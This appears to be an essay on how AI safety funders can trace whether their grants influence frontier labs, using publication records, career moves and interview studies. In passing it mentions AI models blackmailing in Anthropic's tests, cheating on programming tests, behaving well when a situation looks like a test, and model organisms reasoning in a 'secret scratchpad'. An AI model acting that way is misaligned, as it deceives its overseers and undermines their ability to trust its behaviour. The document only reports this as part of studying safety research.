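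The best evidence that companies treat safety knowledge as an asset comes from the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), whose findings are summarised in *On closed-door AI safety research*, interviewed people at autonomous-vehicle companies about why crash data is rarely shared. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than a public good. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to reach the market. Some also feared that the way a company stores and labels its data would reveal how its machine-learning models work. One interviewee said rival companies' cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting "the same data over and over".

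AI labs probably have less to gain from this kind of hoarding. The post's author pointed out in 2025 that a company must demonstrate safety before it can put a self-driving car on the road, while labs faced no such requirement. A reader added that customers have little reason to choose a supplier for lowering the risk of a global catastrophe, since they bear that risk whichever supplier they use. If that is right, labs gain most by hiding fixes for everyday failures, such as models that cheat on programming tests. Labs are also keenest to adopt those fixes, so uptake may be hardest to see for the grants with the most commercially useful results.

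There is more direct testimony that labs withhold research to protect their reputations. This motive would explain the pushback Adler met and the difficulty of publishing a problem without a solution. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's image doesn't explain why DeepMind would hold back the work on OpenAI's models.

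Staff complaints extend beyond safety research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers the departure of an economics researcher in 2025. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had also complained of restrictions when he left in October 2024. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* notes that OpenAI's head of economic research reports to the chief global affairs officer, who is known for damage control. Google made a comparable change in August 2026, moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

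The reporting line brings the people who look after a company's image closer to the research, though it doesn't prove that anybody suppressed a paper. These people have some grounds for caution. One reader of the closed-door post recalled that many news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which the model resorted to blackmail. If labs are protecting their reputation, outsiders who found something wrong with a lab's model are the least likely to get public credit.

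### Research that labs share only with each other

Labs also exchange some information without publishing it. In March 2025, member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously.

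All three categories describe problems. *On closed-door AI safety research* observes that the public description doesn't appear to cover solutions, such as techniques for aligning or controlling a model. If a grantee taught one lab a better way to catch a misbehaving agent, the agreement would apparently not require that lab to share the method. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the members share information of any kind. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

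The Frontier Model Forum's meetings may matter more for tracing influence than its agreement. The Forum gathers biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms, and their discussions helped shape three published briefs. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that labs should publish, those that only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay private. A grantee who attended a meeting could influence several companies at once, and the public would see only a brief published under the Forum's name.

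Labs can also cooperate directly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot alignment evaluation in 2025, and Felstead suggests that labs could also exchange alignment methods and reports of safety incidents. He thinks fear of antitrust law deters them, since regulators may object when competitors cooperate. In 2024, Anthropic asked the American authorities to clarify which kinds of safety coordination they allow.

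Researchers can share ideas casually without any agreement between their labs. One of the former OpenAI employees who spoke to the post's author said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". An idea from a funder's grantee can therefore reach a second lab through the first, without the second lab learning where it originated. An engineer there might truthfully say that the idea came from OpenAI, without knowing that OpenAI got it from a grantee.

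### Hidden uptake and hidden rediscovery

Secrecy can make a funder underestimate or overestimate a grant's influence. Funders underestimate it when labs use the research without disclosing it. This can happen even with methods that a system card would normally mention, because an unreleased model may never get a card. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. If the labs do hold back such models, some of the most important uses of outside safety tests could be on systems that the public never hears about.

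Secrecy can also lead a funder to overestimate influence, because it hides a lab's own earlier work. Suppose a grantee publishes a monitoring method in March and a lab describes a similar one in September. The funder may credit the grantee even though the lab's team had been using the method since the previous autumn without writing it up. If the lab had published as it went along, the funder could have seen from the dates that the lab developed the method independently.

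Together, these errors make every observation less informative instead of cancelling out. To take an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab used a grantee's published method. If it did, there is a 90% chance that a similar method will appear in the lab's work. If it didn't, there is a 30% chance that the lab developed something similar anyway, and in two-thirds of those cases it started before the grantee published.

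If the lab publishes everything, with dates, the funder can discard the cases in which the lab started first. The chance of finding a later match is then 90% if the lab used the method and 10% if it didn't. Finding one raises the estimated probability that the lab used the method from 20% to 69%, and finding none lowers it to 3%. If the lab instead publishes a random half of its work and never reveals when a project began, the chance of a match is 45% if it used the method and 15% if it didn't. A match then raises the estimate only to 43%, and the absence of one lowers it only to 14%.

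This calculation depends heavily on how often labs rediscover outside ideas, which nobody has measured. When Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Shlegeris discussed whether to hire people to blog about AI safety, Greenblatt mentioned the classic objection that "people just reinvent the useful stuff anyway". He understood the researcher Paul Christiano to feel this way about his own influential blog, thinking that either the posts hadn't influenced people or people had reinvented everything in them.

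But Greenblatt was passing on an impression about blog posts, and Shlegeris immediately disagreed. He said reading Christiano's archive was a big part of how the two of them learned to think about AI safety. Greenblatt thought talking to Christiano had probably mattered more. People may also wrongly believe they reinvented something. A researcher who heard half an idea at a party and worked out the rest a month later could sincerely remember it as her own.

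Shlegeris and Greenblatt also describe a case in which influence and rediscovery are hard to separate. Researchers sometimes build "model organisms", AI models that they deliberately make misbehave to study the misbehaviour. Greenblatt recalled that Shlegeris thought this was a promising direction early on, after conversations with Christiano, and probably before Evan Hubinger, Ethan Perez and others wrote the post that set it out. Redwood also discussed it many times with Perez, who went to Anthropic. Those discussions covered a detail that later proved important, a "secret scratchpad" where a model can reason believing that nobody is reading.

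Redwood might have influenced Anthropic's later work of this kind, or both groups might have taken the idea from Christiano. Perez and Hubinger might also have come up with it themselves. The published papers can't show which of these happened, and the people involved may remember the conversations differently. A dated note of what Redwood told Perez would at least have established who had which idea first.

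## Career records of researchers who change employer

Researchers name their employers on public profiles and papers, so a lab can't easily hide whom it has hired. A funder may never learn what Redwood told Perez, but anyone can look up where Perez went to work. Career records are therefore some of the easiest evidence to collect about a secretive company. One person could probably go through several hundred profiles in a few weeks.

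When a lab hires a researcher who knows about an idea, it gains that knowledge but may still ignore the idea. The best research on how often people take ideas to a new employer comes from other industries.

### Know-how that documents leave out

Tracking researchers who change employer makes sense if they carry knowledge that their papers don't contain. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. Collins gives the example of Russian measurements of sapphire that Western scientists could not repeat until 1999, about 20 years later. He attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not reached them.

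Collins's earlier study, *The TEA Set* (1974), is more detailed. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of high-pressure gas laser, and physicists elsewhere tried to build their own. Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one.

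Anyone who had built the simple version of the laser could build another in a few days, but the articles didn't tell a beginner which details mattered. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes physicists who had only a circuit diagram and naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench. This made one wire too long, and the laser failed. Visitors to a working laboratory would have seen a frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

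Written instructions could also make a detail seem more important than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, implying that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third filed them roughly into shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

Collins's search for the laboratories also shows how little citations can reveal early on. When he looked for papers that cited the original articles, he found only one of the seven. A list of job changes would also have missed most of the twelve main transfers of information he mapped, because only four involved somebody moving for a long period. The rest happened through visits and phone calls.

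MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented", and developing them again would partly mean reinventing them. In a later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, American designers told the two researchers that a newcomer, even one with a background in the right physics, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but could not.

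The Soviet atomic bomb project was a large-scale test of how useful documents are. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Its scientists took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original.

But they also had to create a nuclear industry in that time, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. Some of the American designers' testimony came from a campaign against a nuclear test ban, which gave them a reason to stress how much depended on their experience. The first bombs other countries tested all seem to have worked, mostly with little personal help from an earlier programme. Determined people can recreate know-how, so a lab that never hires a grantee might learn the same things anyway, but later.

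### What is tacit in safety research

Much safety research is easier to copy than a laser. A lab can download a grantee's code and test questions and run them exactly as she did. If she proposes a capability threshold, the lab can copy the wording into its policy.

The tacit part is plausibly judgement. An experienced evaluator has a sense of whether a low score means that the model can't do the task or that the tester prompted it badly. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts may be quicker to notice that a model is behaving well because the situation looks like a test. A paper on catching misbehaving agents will usually include the monitoring prompt that worked but not the ones that failed, and a researcher who remembers the failures can save her new colleagues weeks of work. Greenblatt's impression that he learned more from talking to Christiano than from reading the blog is consistent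 with this.

Nobody appears to have repeated Collins's study with safety techniques, so we can only guess how much of the knowledge behind them is tacit. The amount probably varies by subject. A lab that can already run a test should gain less from hiring its inventor than from hiring someone who knows how to design the next one.

### What happens to inventors' ideas when they move

Patents name both the inventor and the company, so economists can use them to follow people from one firm to another. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) describes one of the first studies to do this, by Almeida and Kogut (1999). It found that regions where people moved more often between local firms also had more local flows of knowledge, as measured by patent citations. The job moves may have spread knowledge, but some other feature of a region could have encouraged both.

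Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-hiring*, studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Recruits built on ideas from their old firms more often than colleagues who had never worked there. Whether a move transferred knowledge also depended partly on the hiring firm, so a funder shouldn't assume that two labs will learn equally from similar recruits.

Neither study shows whether the hiring firm would have used the ideas without the recruit, because good work attracts both job offers and imitators. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of their work was one factor in whether they moved.

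Singh and Agrawal tried to separate the effect of hiring an inventor from the firm's existing interest in that inventor's work. They paired each of 3,976 patents by inventors who later changed firms with a patent from the same year and field whose inventor had stayed at the same firm, then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move. The hiring firms were already citing their future recruits' patents more often than the matched ones, in some cases years before the recruits arrived. Comparing citations only after the move would have attributed this difference to the hire, so Singh and Agrawal subtracted it.

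Even after this correction, hiring an inventor roughly tripled the firm's use of her earlier patents. The estimated increase was 202%, or 219% in the version Singh and Agrawal published in 2011. The absolute change was small, about one extra citation a year for every 40 patents.

Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own earlier work, and only a third came from inventors at the firm who didn't collaborate with her. Her share stayed high over time, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues absorbed what she knew. Companies that hired an inventor often seem to have gained one more person who used her ideas, with much less effect on everyone else.

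Singh and Agrawal's data could include only people who filed patents both before and after changing employers. They point out that this omits a recruit who stops patenting because her new job is to pass her knowledge on to others. The equivalent at an AI lab is a researcher who joins, teaches a team how to test for sabotage and never publishes again. A study based on publications would omit her, even though she might be the most influential hire.

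### Where alumni of safety programmes go

MATS and GovAI, the two programmes with the best public figures, both report that most alumni stay in the field. MATS says it has trained 446 fellows over four years, that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. According to a separate MATS notice, the 80% covers only people who graduated before 2025.

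GovAI says that about 60% of its fellowship alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or different fields. Those fields include AI safety more broadly, which MATS would count as a success, so the two percentages don't show that MATS is better at keeping people.

They also don't show how many people went to frontier labs. GovAI gives no count for Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Microsoft, which hired from GovAI's year-long research scholars. Its fellows also went to the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks and the Frontier Model Forum, where they might influence several labs without working for one. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, so a funder that supports it could ask how many alumni went to each lab, and which teams they joined if it has that information.

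The team an alumnus joins matters because a safety programme's alumni don't all do safety work. In a 2024 analysis of its alumni, MATS listed three who said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them described their work as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, though one said "alignment and pretraining". Public profiles often give only a vague title such as "member of technical staff", which could cover any of these jobs. An alumnus on a pretraining team may be less likely to use a safety method he learned at MATS, but if he does, the method will affect the model from the start.

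Alumni can also say what a programme gave them. Of the 123 alumni who responded to a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. More engaged and successful alumni tend to be the ones who reply to such surveys. Résumés and references help a person get a job without giving the new employer any of the programme's ideas.

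### Comparing a lab before and after a hire

A funder can apply Singh and Agrawal's method to research topics. Suppose a lab hires a grantee who studies sabotage by AI agents. In the two years before she arrives, 2% of the lab's papers are about sabotage, and in the two years after, 8% are. Over the same period, the share at other labs rises from 2% to 5%. Interest in the topic was growing everywhere, so the funder subtracts the rise at the other labs:

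estimated effect = (8% − 2%) − (5% − 2%) = 3 percentage points

If the lab published 200 papers in those later two years, 16 were about sabotage. It would have published 10 if it had followed the trend at other labs, so the estimated effect of the hire is six additional papers.

This assumes that the lab would have followed the general trend without her. But perhaps its managers had already decided to set up a sabotage team, and she filled one of five advertised posts. If another candidate would have done just as well, the topic would have reached 8% anyway, and her real effect would be zero even though the estimate is 3 points. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that their own results have this weakness, since firms hire people in areas where they already plan to work. Closer matching reduced the problem, but they say only something like random assignment of recruits would settle the question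 of cause.

A funder can at least look for signs of such a plan in old job advertisements and in the trend before the hire. If the lab's share of sabotage papers was already growing faster than everyone else's in the year before she started, the lab's interest probably led to the hire.

Secrecy can distort the result even more. Suppose the hire does cause the extra work, but the lab decides that sabotage research is too sensitive and publishes only 2 of the 16 papers. About 1% of its 186 public papers are then on sabotage. The estimate becomes (1% − 2%) − (5% − 2%), or minus 4 points, and the funder would wrongly conclude that the hire had reduced the lab's focus on sabotage research.

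| What happened at the lab | Change in its published papers | Change at other labs | Estimated effect | Real effect on the lab's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hire caused the extra work | 2% to 8% | 2% to 5% | +3 points | +3 points |
| The lab had already planned the work | 2% to 8% | 2% to 5% | +3 points | 0 |
| The hire caused the work, but the lab kept most of it secret | 2% to 1% | 2% to 5% | −4 points | +3 points |

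If the other labs hired people from the same training programme, part of their rise is also due to the programme, so subtracting that rise understates the programme's influence.

A lab usually publishes too few safety papers to reveal the effect of a single hire. The safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted average about ten per lab per year, so 8% of a lab's safety papers is less than one paper a year. Singh and Agrawal could detect their effect because they had thousands of patents. A funder would need to pool many hires across several labs. It would then learn whether hiring tends to change research topics, but less than it wants to know about any one grant.

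### From "our alumni work there" to "our ideas are used there"

A training programme's list of alumni at labs does not show that those labs use its ideas. For example, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features an alumna who wrote a paper during the programme on steering a language model, or changing its behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. The paper won an award at a major conference in 2024, and she joined Anthropic as a research scientist, but neither fact shows that Anthropic uses the paper's ideas.

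MATS very likely helped her write the paper, since it says the paper was a result of the programme. Her move put someone with first-hand experience of the method inside Anthropic. But this doesn't establish that Anthropic uses the method, or does so because of her. Anthropic's researchers could have read the paper without hiring its author. Her arrival is better evidence that the company gained her judgement about steering, including whatever she learned from attempts she left out of the paper. That judgement might include a good reason not to use the method.

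The fact that a lab employs a programme's alumni is only weak evidence that it adopted the programme's methods. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab adopted a programme's monitoring method through its alumni. If it did, the lab must have employed at least one of them. But even without adopting the method, a big lab that recruits safety researchers would probably have hired someone from a programme with hundreds of alumni, say with 95% probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100 ÷ 95, or about 1.05, and learning that the lab employed an alumnus raises the funder's estimate from 20% to about 21%.

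More specific career evidence can change the funder's estimate much more. Suppose the person who developed the method joined the lab's monitoring team six months before the team began using something similar. The funder might expect such a sequence 30% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it isn't. The evidence is then six times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the estimate from 20% to 60%. These probabilities are invented, and the 5% should be higher if the lab was recruiting for a project it had already planned. A funder can collect the necessary details with little effort by recording what each grantee worked on, when she moved and which team she joined.

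Many MATS mentors work at labs, so an idea can also start at a lab and return to it through a fellow. If an Anthropic researcher suggests a project to a fellow, who completes it and then joins Anthropic, the lab may appear to have adopted an idea from MATS when the idea came from its own employee. The programme still deserves credit for training the fellow, and perhaps for a result that the mentor had no time to produce. A funder can spot many of these cases by recording who mentored whom.

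### People who leave labs, and people who never join

Programmes tend to advertise how many alumni have joined labs and say less about how many have left. If twelve join a lab over three years and nine leave, the programme can truthfully say that twelve went there, though only three remain. Since recruits in Singh and Agrawal's study remained the main users of their own ideas, a lab may well stop using a grantee's method after she resigns. The same could happen when a company breaks up a team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. Unless the members had taught their colleagues, some of their know-how probably left with them.

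People who leave a lab also take ideas with them. Suppose a former lab employee starts a nonprofit, wins a grant and publishes a test for deceptive behaviour, and her old lab later describes something similar. A funder who looks only at the grant and the two publications will conclude that outside research influenced the lab. Her career record raises the possibility that she learned the approach at the lab, or that both versions came from work she did there. She may be unable to say which, because former employees often have a duty of confidentiality. She may also still talk to her old colleagues, so ideas could keep passing both ways after the departure date on her profile.

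A funder should therefore record departures as carefully as arrivals, including where people went and what they worked on next. The alumna who joined Anthropic has since mentored several MATS cohorts, so even a researcher who stays at a lab can bring the lab's ideas back to the programme that trained her.

Redwood Research nearly dissolved so that its people could join AI companies, according to Shlegeris and Greenblatt. A funder that measured success by how many of its grantees labs hired would have counted this as a great success. The companies would probably have learned a great deal about controlling untrusted models. But much of Redwood's later work might have stayed inside those companies, and there would have been no independent Redwood to publish its ideas or advise several labs at once.

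Redwood survived, so it can still advise labs from outside, but a list of job changes doesn't show this. A Redwood researcher who joined a lab and was ignored there would appear on the list as a success.

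## Interviews with lab staff and grantees

A funder who wants to know whether a lab listened to a researcher it hired could ask her colleagues. In a planned interview study, someone outside the lab chooses a list of people, asks each of them roughly the same questions once, and compares the answers. This is more systematic than collecting accounts of unpublished work from whoever replies to a forum author. It also does not require a lasting relationship with an informant or written confirmation from the company.

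Nobody appears to have used an interview study to measure what outside safety research changed at an AI lab. But evaluators have long used interviews to trace the effects of medical research, social science and political campaigns, and their results suggest what a funder could expect.

### Starting from the grant: the Payback Framework

Buxton and Hanney introduced the Payback Framework in 1996 to work out what medical research had achieved. An evaluator follows one funded project through seven stages, from the original idea to any effect on health, by interviewing researchers and checking their claims against documents. The evaluator then sorts the results into five categories: knowledge, benefits to later research, policy, health and the wider economy. *Research impact* (Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues, 2016) reviewed methods of this kind and found that Payback was the most popular,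 used in 27 of 110 studies.

The framework also encourages evaluators to find out what people already knew when the project began and what similar work was under way. An AI safety funder would need the same information to judge what would have happened without the research.

In *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects* (2009), Kalucy, Jackson-Bowers and colleagues tried the Payback Framework on four Australian projects that had each received about A$150,000. They interviewed the project leaders and asked them to suggest people who had used the findings. The thirteen interviews revealed more about impact than citations or documents did. The documents mostly showed that researchers had publicised their findings, not that anyone had acted on them.

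The project leaders knew a lot about effects close to them, such as new skills in their teams or changes in local practice, but much less about effects on the wider health system. They also found it hard to separate the effects of one project from those of their other work. A grantee with grants from five funders on the same subject would have the same difficulty telling one of them what its money had achieved.

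Finding and booking interviewees took 39 follow-up emails and 19 phone calls. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and each hour of recording took about three hours to transcribe. Analysing the transcripts and writing the case studies took one person about 15 days. Software has since made transcription faster, but busy people are no easier to book. The average wait between first contact and interview was 13 days, whereas Coefficient Giving once approved $10 million 12 days after a first conversation. Interviews are therefore better suited to reviewing a finished programme than to deciding on a quick renewal.

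### Starting from the contact: SIAMPI

SIAMPI, an EU-funded project, evaluated research by starting with the contacts between researchers and the people who might use their work. *Final report on social impacts of research* (Barker, Cox and colleagues, 2011) calls a contact a "productive interaction" if it leads either side to change what it does. The contact can be direct, such as a meeting or a phone call; indirect, through a publication or an exhibition; or financial, such as a research contract. The evaluator lists the main contacts, interviews both sides about what changed, and looks for evidence connecting the two. This method suits AI labs because it includes private advice and conversation from the start.

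In Wales, university researchers developed a social marketing campaign for the fire services, and evaluators could attribute a fall in grass fires to it. The evaluators also learned that a consultant who knew the researchers had introduced them to the fire department, which no citation would have revealed. In Spain, many humanities and social science researchers had known the users of their work for more than 20 years and often collaborated with them without a contract.

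SIAMPI works only if the researchers can say whom they talked to. At Leiden University's medical centre, two of the three departments in the study couldn't supply enough information about their users, so the evaluators interviewed only the researchers. At a Dutch health institute that kept close ties with its users, the evaluators interviewed 15 managers and programme coordinators and 20 outsiders. A funder is in the same position as the Leiden evaluators when a grantee has "shared feedback with a frontier developer" and promised not to say which one.

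Greenhalgh and colleagues found that health researchers had rarely used SIAMPI, and suggested that this was because it is complex, expensive and poor at comparing projects. A funder with 200 grants could use it on only a few.

### Hiding the subject: the bellwether method

An interviewer who asks "did our grantee influence you?" suggests the answer. To avoid this problem when evaluating the Packard Foundation's campaign for universal preschool in California, the Harvard Family Research Project interviewed "bellwethers", influential people such as legislators, journalists and business leaders whose jobs required them to follow many policy issues. Coffman and Reed say in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* that at least half of the bellwethers should have no special connection to the issue, and none should know beforehand which issue the evaluator cares about.

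In California, the bellwethers expected a conversation about education policy for children. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* reports that interviewers first asked them for the top three issues on the state's agenda, "not just issues related to children". The interviewers brought up preschool only later, when they asked how likely the policy was to succeed and who its main advocates were. They interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008. Partway through the campaign, Coffman, Weiss and colleagues (2009), in *Preschool for California's Children*, concluded that preschool was firmly on the agenda and had gained support among policymakers, where it had almost none before.

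An interview that doesn't name the issue can show that it has become a higher priority, but not who raised it. To trace influence, a funder would have to withhold the grantee's name instead. The interviewer could tell lab staff that the subject is how labs improve their safety tests, ask which outside work they have used in the past year, and note whose work they mention. Lab staff would probably guess the purpose if a well-known funder interviewed them itself, so someone else should do the interviews.

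The Lewin Group did the opposite when it evaluated the Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American campaign group. Harvard Family Research Project (2007) describes almost 70 interviews, some with the Center's critics, in which everyone knew the Center was the subject. The interviews produced detailed comments on the Center's work but couldn't show how many people would have thought of it unprompted.

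### Who in AI safety agrees to talk

Many people in AI safety are willing to be interviewed. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the nonprofit FAR AI published in 2024, is based on 17 semi-structured interviews. Everyone got roughly the same questions, but the conversation could wander. The author wanted to record ideas that people in the field had shared mostly in conversation, such as over lunch at a lab, and never written down. The questions covered what human-level AI would look like, how it could cause a catastrophe, how to prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. Several interviewees let the author quote them by name.

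*The 2025 Peregrine Report* (MxSchons, 2025) draws on interviews with 48 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Interviewers asked them which projects would help most over the next two years if money and talent were unlimited. The organisers passed the resulting 208 proposals to Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and other funders.

Neither study measured influence, and their questions were easier to answer than a funder's would be. Lab employees could describe what they wanted built without revealing anything about their employer, and they had a reason to take part because their proposals would reach people with money. A funder might ask who first suggested a particular test, and answering that requires a good memory, may embarrass a colleague and could involve confidential information.

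Lab staff have also taken part in larger exercises. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, had been signed by 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies by late July 2026. The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so signing probably felt fairly safe, yet 267 people withheld their names. A funder should therefore offer anonymity from the start. Almost half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, which suggests that a study relying on volunteers would over-represent one company.

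### Forgetting where an idea came from

Oxfam GB commissioned *Evaluation of Oxfam's advocacy work for June 2007 G8 Meeting* (2007), which appeared five months after the summit. Many of the 15 journalists interviewed for it had trouble remembering what Oxfam had sent them, or even what they had written about the summit themselves. An engineer at an AI lab may find it just as hard to recall, two years later, which conversation led to a change in a test.

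Some people don't notice that research has influenced them. Barker and colleagues describe a person who had clearly changed their behaviour because of research but realised this only during the interview. The interview may have uncovered a real influence, but an interviewer who offers a plausible story can also persuade somebody of an influence that never happened. A memory that first appears during an interview therefore needs a document to support it.

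The simplest remedy is to interview people sooner. Coffman and Reed describe "intense period debriefs", which the consultancy Innovation Network devised in 2006 while evaluating a coalition for immigration reform. The coalition's leaders were too busy to talk during the political fight, so the evaluators interviewed them shortly afterwards. A funder could ask for a half-hour interview in the weeks after a lab releases a model, while the people who ran the tests still remember what they changed.

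Grantees can help by keeping a log of their contacts. All four project leaders whom Kalucy and colleagues interviewed said they had presented their work many times, but only one could produce a list of conference presentations. A dated log or memo may also help a lab employee remember, but the interviewer should show it only at the end, because it gives away the answer.

### Politeness, and what a prompted answer is worth

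Nobody seems to have measured how much politeness distorts interviews about influence, but evaluators allow for it. Coffman and Reed describe a scale on which campaigners rate how sure they are of a politician's support. The lowest rating covers a politician who claims to "love the issue" in a small meeting where saying anything else would be awkward. A lab employee may feel the same awkwardness when discussing a friend's grant work, or when talking to a funder who might one day pay for the employee's own work.

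People in AI safety can be blunt about a study's definitions, but it is harder to tell a funder that its grantee's work was useless. Those interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* often told the interviewer that the study's definition of human-level AI was dumb.

How a question is worded can matter more than how friendly the employee is. Suppose the interviewer first asks an open question about where a lab's new test came from. An employee has a 45% chance of naming a grantee if her work influenced the test, and a 15% chance if it didn't, because she is well known and associated with the subject. The employee is therefore three times as likely to name her if the influence is real, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

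Now suppose the interviewer asks directly whether her work influenced the test. If it did, 90% of employees say yes. If it didn't, 60% still say yes, out of politeness or because it sounds plausible. A yes is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if her work influenced the test, and it raises a funder's initial estimate of 20% to 27%. An unprompted mention would raise it to 43%.

The interviewer can ask both questions, starting with the open one. If everyone who names the grantee unprompted would also have said yes to the direct question, there are three possible results.

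| What the employee does | Chance if the influence is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Funder's estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the grantee unprompted | 45% | 15% | 3 | 43% |
| Says yes only when asked directly | 45% | 45% | 1 | 20% |
| Says no when asked directly | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

With these invented numbers, a yes that comes only after a direct question provides no evidence of influence, though it is the answer grantees and funders are most likely to quote. A no is the most informative of the three results, because the employee could easily have said yes to be kind. The interviewer should record "I can't discuss that" separately from a no.

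A funder could estimate the 60% instead of guessing it. The interviewer would ask about several pieces of outside work, including a paper that can't have influenced the test because it came out after the lab made the change. If six in ten employees credit that paper too, the funder can estimate that roughly 60% of employees at that lab will say yes when asked about work that had no influence.

People may also speak more freely if the funder never sees what they said. Some members of the committee advising Kalucy and colleagues were likely to have a say in future grants, so the team withheld the recordings and transcripts from the committee and let interviewees comment on the draft report first.

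### Grantees who claim too much, or know too little

Researchers often report that their work had an effect. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite a survey of 205 health research projects in Hong Kong in which between a third and half of the lead researchers claimed an impact on policy, practice or health services. *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes* lists an Australian survey in which 58% of respondents claimed to have influenced policy and 69% practice. These figures may be accurate, but the Hong Kong study relied entirely on self-reports.

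There is better evidence that researchers expect more influence than they have achieved. In a survey of researchers with grants from Australia's National Breast Cancer Foundation, which Greenhalgh and colleagues also cite, 10% reported that their work had changed policy, while 29% expected it to. Some of the projects had only just finished, so part of the gap may have closed later. Kalucy and colleagues found the same pattern in conversation. People described convincing ways in which their findings could improve health, but had no evidence that this had happened. A statement such as "Several labs are very interested in our monitoring method" likewise describes possible influence without showing that any has occurred.

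A funder can ask the grantee what changed, roughly when, and who at the lab would know. It can then ask that person open questions without revealing what the grantee said. Another Australian team had a panel of experts judge 50 research projects using evidence from surveys, interviews and documents. The panel concluded that 19 had affected policy or practice, although the researchers couldn't always find a document to confirm what they had heard.

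Relying on the people a grantee suggests brings back part of the bias. The users who agreed to talk to Kalucy and colleagues all had strong relationships with the project leaders who had named them. A funder should also interview people the grantee didn't suggest, such as those who wrote the relevant chapter of a system card, and ask the grantee which labs ignored her work. If she can't name any, she is probably not being candid.

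Grantees can also understate their influence. In the Australian trial, a project leader who had stayed in the same job knew more about how others had used the research than two who had moved away and changed subject. The grantee in the memo example would have truthfully told an interviewer that she knew of no change at the lab.

### Staff who think the idea was their own

The Oxfam evaluation has the most useful finding for anyone planning to interview lab staff. It interviewed 16 policymakers, nearly all government officials. Most thought Oxfam had affected the G8 process in some way, but the vast majority said it had not influenced their own views.

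Both statements could be true. Many of the officials worked on development and already agreed with Oxfam, and Oxfam may have influenced their governments through the press. But people may also find it easier to see influence on others than on themselves. Lab researchers have an extra reason to remember an idea as their own, since their reputation depends partly on having ideas.

An interviewer can reduce the problem by asking about the history of the test before asking who deserves credit for it. For example, the interviewer can ask what the team ran in January, what had changed by June, who first said that the old version was inadequate, and whether anyone had already planned to replace it. The last question addresses whether the lab would have replaced the test anyway, and an engineer can answer it without admitting that somebody else had the idea.

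Interviewees' answers are still opinions, as the Oxfam evaluators stress about their own interviews. They also point out that they couldn't reach the politicians and chief negotiators who made the decisions. A funder may likewise get interviews with the engineers who ran a test but not with the manager who chose it.

The evaluators tried to make up for the weak testimony with arithmetic. Oxfam had spent about €450,000 on the summit, which was 0.06% of the €750 million by which Germany had increased its aid. They reasoned that the campaign was good value if Oxfam had at least 0.06% of the influence on the decision, and they thought it reasonable to assume that it did. But no interview can distinguish 0.06% of the influence from none. An AI safety funder could justify almost any grant this way by dividing the grant's cost by the damage a catastrophe would do.

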